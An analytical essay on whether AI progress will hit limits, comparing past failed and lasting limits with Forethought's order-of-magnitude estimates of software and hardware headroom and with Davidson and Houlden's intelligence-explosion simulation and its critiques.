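People have often predicted that other trends were about to reach their limits, and their record might help us judge how much to trust such predictions about AI. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) collects some of the worst examples. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that figure in 1921, though Dublin didn't have the data. Later experts kept proposing new maximums, which life expectancy exceeded an average of five years after publication. From 1840 to 2000, female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest rose by about three months a year, from 45 in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan.

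Alexander adds two examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. New solar installations also kept growing, even though the International Energy Agency's annual outlooks repeatedly showed them levelling off. The solar example is a little unfair to the agency because it presents its main projections as scenarios based on government policies, not as forecasts. The agency also never projected a ceiling on total solar power, since adding a constant number of panels each year would still increase the total.

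Alexander's example of a trend that stopped is the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine until the SR-71's flight in 1976, and no jet has beaten it in the fifty years since. The limit was partly economic. The X-15 rocket plane had already flown faster in the 1960s, but nobody wanted to pay for a faster jet.

The airspeed record also shows how Lindy's rule behaves. The trend ran for about 73 years, from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903 to 1976. The rule's median estimate of the time remaining would have been too short before 1940 and too long after it. Over the whole life of a trend, the rule is right about half the time, but it can't be used to tell when the trend is about to end. In 1976, it still gave a 99% chance that the record would keep rising for another year.

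These examples are almost certainly a biased sample, because Oeppen and Vaupel were writing about broken limits and Alexander was collecting notable mistakes. It is also much easier to show that a limit has failed than that it has held. One year's official statistics can refute a limit on average life expectancy, but a limit that survives for fifty years might still fail in the fifty-first. If 20 of 100 announced limits fail and people remember only those 20, it will seem that such announcements are always wrong.

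These lists rarely include mistakes in the other direction. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach speeds of 10 gigahertz within about a decade. Clock speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz a few years later because the chips got too hot, and the fastest desktop processors today run at only about 6. Life expectancy has also become a less clear example since 2002. Another twenty years at the old rate would have taken the record for women to about 89.5, but by 2020 it was around 88. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived countries had been slowing since 1990.

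When judging whether a limit will hold, how someone derived it seems to matter more than how often limits fail in general. In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated from the properties of light and semiconductors that a solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction could turn at most about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Later refinements raised the figure to about 34%, and no such cell has beaten it. This limit has lasted more than sixty years, while projections of how many solar panels people would install failed within a year or two. The limit applies only to single-junction cells, though, and engineers have since passed 34% by stacking junctions that absorb different colours of light.

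## Forethought's estimate of the distance to the limits of software and hardware

Shockley and Queisser's limit on solar cells has held because they derived it from physics. Forethought attempts something similar for AI in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), a research note it describes as rough. The note divides future progress among better software, better chips and more chips, and estimates how much each could add in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute.

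| Source of progress | Room for improvement | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 OOMs | Guesses about how far learning could improve on the brain |
| Better chips | About 2 OOMs with current technology, 6 in all | The energy needed to erase a bit |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 5 OOMs | Sunlight that people could capture on Earth |
| More chips, powered by the whole sun | About 14 OOMs | The sun's total output |

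Effective compute is the product of software, chip technology and chip production, so Forethought adds their orders of magnitude (OOMs). Software and chip technology together give about 18 OOMs. Chip production raises the total to 23 with energy from Earth, or 32 with all the sun's energy. Forethought leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits.

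### From heat to arithmetic

The chip estimate starts from Landauer's limit, which at room temperature allows about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bit erasures per joule. To turn erasures into arithmetic, Forethought has to decide how many bits a chip must erase in each operation. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so 8 bits disappear. Forethought allows a little extra for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10. The limit is then

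$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20}}{10} = 3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about $10^{13}$, which leaves room for a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs. Most of that would need a new kind of chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the current kind can improve only about 200-fold.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates, and many of them discard information. If a multiplication erased 300 bits, the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 OOMs to 5. Cooling the chip would reduce the energy needed for each erasure, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved. But Forethought says reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could raise the ceiling.

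The estimate for chip production depends less on physics. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and 10–20% of them are used for AI, so Forethought puts AI's share at 0.1–0.3%. It thinks this share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by a factor of about 3,000. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, and solar power in space could multiply this by another billion. The 100-fold rise is a judgement about how much electricity people would let AI use, which might be 5% or 60%.

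Forethought rounds the 6.5 down to 6 and the 5.5 down to 5 in its totals. Without the rounding, the total with energy from Earth would be about 24 OOMs instead of 23, so the rounding lowers the combined limit nearly tenfold. This hardly matters here, because the software estimate is uncertain by a factor of a million.

### From the automated researcher to the brain

Nobody has derived a limit for learning like Landauer's limit for computation, so Forethought uses the human brain as an intermediate point. It estimates how far AI is behind the brain, and then how far the brain is behind the best possible learner.

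A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for 30 years performs about $10^{24}$ in total. The March note compares this with the $10^{29}$ operations that Forethought expected would be needed to train GPT-6, then a future model. If each of those operations is about as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 learns 5 OOMs less efficiently than a person. The note then adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain, giving a range of 9 to 15 OOMs with a midpoint of 12.

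The estimate of 4 to 10 comes from a longer Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025. Like Eth and Davidson, they start from ASARA, the AI that fully automates AI research, and try to estimate how far above it the limit is. For concreteness, they suppose that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

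In what Forethought calls a toy calculation, training ASARA takes $10^{28}$ operations, which makes it 4 OOMs less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. The amounts of computation used by ASARA's training and by the brain are both uncertain, so Forethought widens the estimate to 2 to 6 OOMs. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain gives 6 to 16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11.

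The midpoints of 12 and 11 are therefore not independent, because they share the same figure for improvements on the brain. They differ by 1 because GPT-6 was assumed to need ten times as much training as ASARA. A less efficient ASARA would have more room to improve, but the ceiling would be the same. The range of 4 to 10 is the important one for estimating how far machines could surpass people.

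### Seven ways to learn better than a brain

Davidson and Houlden build that range from seven possible improvements.

| Improvement | Reason | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^9$ data points in 30 years | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | Experts in machine learning spend at most eight hours a day on learning that bears on their work | At least 3 to 10 times |
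| Better data | People learn much faster from outstanding teachers, and AI could prepare even better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints | Signals cross the brain slowly, synapses learn only from what is near them, and the brain can't reuse one set of weights in several places | 3 to 100 times |
| Human variation | Combining the best mutations might add more than 100 IQ points | 3 to 10 times |
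| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome can hold only about $10^9$ bits of instructions | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | Copies of an AI could share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

The low ends of the ranges multiply to about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the high ends to about 90 trillion, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden think 14 OOMs seems extremely high and that some of the gains may overlap, so they lower the upper end to 10 OOMs.

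The first row has by far the widest range. Its estimate relies on the *Chinchilla* scaling rule, published by DeepMind researchers in 2022. They found that a fixed training budget produces the best language model when developers use about 20 tokens (small pieces of text) per model parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter, a brain would need $2 \times 10^{15}$ data points, 2 million times as many as it gets. Receiving them at one per second would take over 60 million years. A smaller brain with more experience could then learn just as well with much less computation. Tamay Besiroglu wrote code to calculate the saving and got 4.5 OOMs.

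This extrapolates the rule a long way. A saving of 4.5 OOMs would reduce a human lifetime of learning to about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, far fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The answer also depends on what counts as a data point. If one second of seeing and hearing counts as a thousand data points instead of one, the brain's shortage of data drops from a factor of 2 million to a factor of 2,000. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance may be completely different for brains, which is why their range starts at 10.

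The estimates in the second and third rows may also be too high. A machine learning expert spent years learning to see, speak and plan before she could benefit from a lecture on statistics, and we can't assume those years are irrelevant. Better textbooks would not help with that early learning, and evolution has had a very long time to improve how infants learn.

The overlap is clearest in the fifth and sixth rows, because combining the best mutations would presumably improve the brain's learning algorithm. If two rows include the same gain, it is counted twice at the low end as well as the high end, but Davidson and Houlden lower only the high end.

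### Three choices about the prior

Davidson and Houlden spread probability evenly from 6 to 16 OOMs in their simulation, which is a log-uniform distribution over multiples of effective compute from a million to ten quadrillion. The figures in the rest of this subsection are calculated from their ranges and are not results they report.

The median is 11 OOMs, or $10^{11}$. The mean in plain units is

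$$\frac{10^{16} - 10^6}{\ln 10^{10}} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{14},$$

more than 4,000 times the median, because means and medians diverge on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who reports this mean should expect it to be too high with 86% probability. Averaging the OOMs instead gives 11, the same as the median.

Adding the high ends of the ranges gives the right total only if every improvement turns out to be as large as it could be. If the seven gains are instead independent, and each is log-uniform within its range, their total has a mean of 9 OOMs above the brain, as before, but a standard deviation of only about 1.4. The total then has a 90% chance of lying between 6.7 and 11.3, and only about a 1% chance of exceeding 12. If the seven gains rise and fall together, the total is spread evenly from 4 to 14, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The truth is probably between these cases, since a brain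 that is far from optimal in one way may well be far from optimal in others.

Lowering the upper end from 14 to 10 OOMs above the brain moves the midpoint from 9 to 7, a factor of 100. The paper gives its reasons for the change in one sentence.

| Prior for the distance from ASARA to the limit | Median | Central 90% range | Chance of more than 10 OOMs | Mean in plain units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
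| Even spread from 6 to 16 OOMs, as published | 11 OOMs | 6.5 to 15.5 | 60% | $4.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Even spread from 6 to 20 OOMs, without the cut | 13 OOMs | 6.7 to 19.3 | 71% | $3.1 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Independent gains, without the cut | 13 OOMs | 10 to 16 | 95% | $5.8 \times 10^{15}$ |

In the last row, ASARA's distance from the brain is also treated as independent of the seven gains. This row has the same median as the row above, but its mean is about 500 times lower because the gains are very unlikely to all be near their maximum at once.

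The published prior gives a 40% chance that the limit is less than 10 OOMs away. Using the same seven guesses but treating the gains as independent and leaving out the cut lowers this chance to 5%.

### What the readers changed

The paper also appeared on a forum, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, where readers questioned the estimate. The forum version gave the sum of the high ends as 12 OOMs, but Lukas Finnveden added them up and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the upper bound of 10 OOMs for the main results, so the two reasons originally given for lowering the figure by 2 OOMs now had to justify lowering it by 4.

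Finnveden also doubted that 14 OOMs was so extreme. Davidson and Houlden had noted that no one had seen gains in training efficiency this large. Epoch found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, and it found no examples of much bigger gains. But Epoch's figure measures how much less computation developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, whereas the 6 to 16 OOMs describe how much better a system could get with a fixed amount of computation. The first kind of gain has an obvious limit, because nobody can train a rival to GPT-2 with a handful of operations. Davidson accepted that this weakened the historical argument against a high upper bound.

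Finnveden gave the cost of transistors as an example of larger gains. He thought it had fallen by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted that he had chosen a favourable case. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, so much of their improvement was catching up. He estimated that the brain performs $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations per joule, somewhat more than the best chips. Landauer's limit is about 6 OOMs above the brain's figure.

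This comparison is useful because it measures the distance from something evolution built to a known physical limit. It is a reference class with only one member, but it falls inside the range of 4 to 10 OOMs for learning. Davidson remarked that 6 OOMs is only about half of 14 on a logarithmic scale, though the difference between them is a factor of 100 million.

Another commenter raised a more basic objection, asking why better data could improve learning 300-fold but not 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. Known physical limits barely constrain these guesses, and the commenter worried that readers would mistake a formal model for strong evidence. Davidson explained that he had asked various people how learning could improve on the brain and how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. He had added the row on better learning algorithms after a reviewer pointed out that further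 fundamental improvements were possible, and he called that row especially ungrounded.

Davidson conceded that the true uncertainty about the limit is much wider than the range in the model. He still thought the list was informative, because the interviews turned up several large improvements on the brain when they could have turned up none. The interviews are some evidence that the brain is well short of the limit, but very little evidence about where the limit is. He also thought that someone could improve the estimate substantially with a week of research and interviews.

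If Davidson had spread his probability evenly from 1 to 21 OOMs instead of 6 to 16, the median would still be 11, but the mean in plain units would rise 50,000-fold, to about $2 \times 10^{19}$. Someone who reports the mean would therefore report a much higher expected limit only because they were less sure of it.

### How the limit affects the forecast

The distance to the limit is one of four inputs to Davidson and Houlden's simulation of what happens after ASARA. They hold hardware constant and let AI improve its own software. The result depends heavily on $r$, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort on it doubles. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, so progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

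Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is $D$ OOMs away and software has already covered $d$ of them, then

$$r = r_0\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right).$$

Forethought's median starting value $r_0$ is 1.2. With a limit 11 OOMs away, $r$ drops below 1 after only 1.8 OOMs, and progress slows from then on. The position of the limit therefore affects the pace of progress long before software approaches it.

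Davidson and Houlden estimate a 57% chance that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance for at least ten years. A year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent annual rate for hardware and software combined. Finnveden tried different settings to see what produces the 18% figure. The chance of compressing at least ten years into one was about 60% with no limit, and 33% with a limit that has no effect until software reaches it. The rest of the drop to 18% comes from the assumption that $r$ declines all the way to the limit, which Davidson and Houlden say could easily be very wrong in either direction.

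Davidson also reran the simulation with the upper bound for improvements on the brain raised from 10 OOMs to 16, which is 2 more than the corrected sum, in case some of the ranges were too low. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of fifteen years' progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. So an error in the upper bound mainly affects the forecast chance of extreme speed-ups.

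The guess about the limit also affects the estimate of $r$. Davidson and Houlden first put $r$ at 1.7, then lowered it to 1.2 because developers will use up some of the easier improvements before ASARA arrives. They calculated this reduction by assuming that the limit is about 10 OOMs away and that software will advance by 3 OOMs by 2030. If the limit is 20 OOMs away, the same calculation gives an $r$ of about 1.4, and progress keeps speeding up for about 6 OOMs instead of 1.7 OOMs. The simulation draws $r$ and the distance to the limit independently, so it leaves out this connection.

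Converting the distance into years requires a rate of progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute to software, so at that pace software alone would take 22 years to cover 11 OOMs. If software's share is instead 46%, the 2026 estimate for task lengths, it would take 24 years. Faster progress would shorten this time but would not change the limit.

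Software may also be unable to reach its limit on fixed hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in computing power, which rules out runaway improvement in software alone. Since METR's task lengths and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in one must be proportional to growth in the other. On this model, if computing power stopped growing, task lengths would stop growing too, however far software was from its limit.

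The evidence doesn't settle which model is right. Two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will look proportional even if neither causes the other to grow, and Whitfill and colleagues describe their additional experimental evidence as limited. But their model shows why a forecaster needs separate estimates of where the software limit is and how close anyone could get to it without more chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

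### Effective compute and ability

Even if we knew the limit of effective compute precisely, we wouldn't know how capable the resulting machine would be. If ASARA's training is worth one human lifetime of learning, the median limit of 11 OOMs corresponds to 100 billion lifetimes, roughly the number of people who have ever lived. A mind with that much training might discover most of physics in an afternoon, or it might spend most of the extra training on refinements that make no practical difference.

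Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies that think 4 times as fast and are significantly more capable. In their example, 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts become 30 million superintelligent ones. Each of these outperforms the top human expert by about three times as much as the top expert outperforms a median one.

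If every further million-fold increase added another three such gaps, which is a crude extrapolation of one guess, the range of limits would be very different.

| Distance from ASARA to the limit | Increase in effective compute | Lead over the top expert, in gaps between top and median experts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs (low end) | A million times | 3 |
| 11 OOMs (median) | 100 billion times | 5.5 |
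| 14.6 OOMs (mean in plain units) | 430 trillion times | 7.3 |
| 16 OOMs (high end) | 10 quadrillion times | 8 |

The high end of Forethought's estimate is ten billion times the low end in effective compute, but less than three times the low end in expert gaps. Using the mean instead of the median changes the estimate by a factor of more than 4,000 in effective compute and 1.3 in expert gaps.

Davidson and Houlden's model uses another unit, in which software doubles when it improves as much as if twice as many copies were working in parallel. They estimate that doubling training efficiency equals about two of these doublings, because it makes each system more capable as well as cheaper. An improvement of 11 OOMs in training efficiency therefore equals about 22 OOMs of extra copies. Both figures describe the same software, but a reader who sees only "22 OOMs" could easily think the limit is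 a hundred billion times further away.

The efficiency gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the problem. A sorting method whose work grows as $n \log_2 n$ is about 100 times as efficient as one whose work grows as $n^2$ on a list of a thousand items, and about 50,000 times as efficient on a list of a million. Stating the gain in OOMs therefore requires choosing which problems to average over. AI developers may use future systems on much larger problems than today's, which would change the average.

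The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027, relies less on efficiency. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 version of its model, in which research ability depends partly on *research taste*, meaning how well a system chooses experiments and learns from them. The group considers taste a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers. It estimates how fast taste will improve by looking at how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various measures.

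Progress in this model eventually levels off at what the group calls the limits of intelligence. These limits slow progress somewhat but usually don't much affect how long it takes to reach artificial superintelligence, which the group defines as a system that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as the best humans outperform a median professional on virtually all cognitive tasks.

That definition helps explain why the limits matter so little. By the rough conversion above, a lead of two gaps takes about 4 OOMs, which is less than the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range. Progress in the AI Futures Project's model can slow for other reasons well before it reaches the limits. With median settings and improvements in taste alone, each doubling of the speed-up AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last, even when the group leaves out the limits. In 38% of its simulations,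 the doublings get faster instead.
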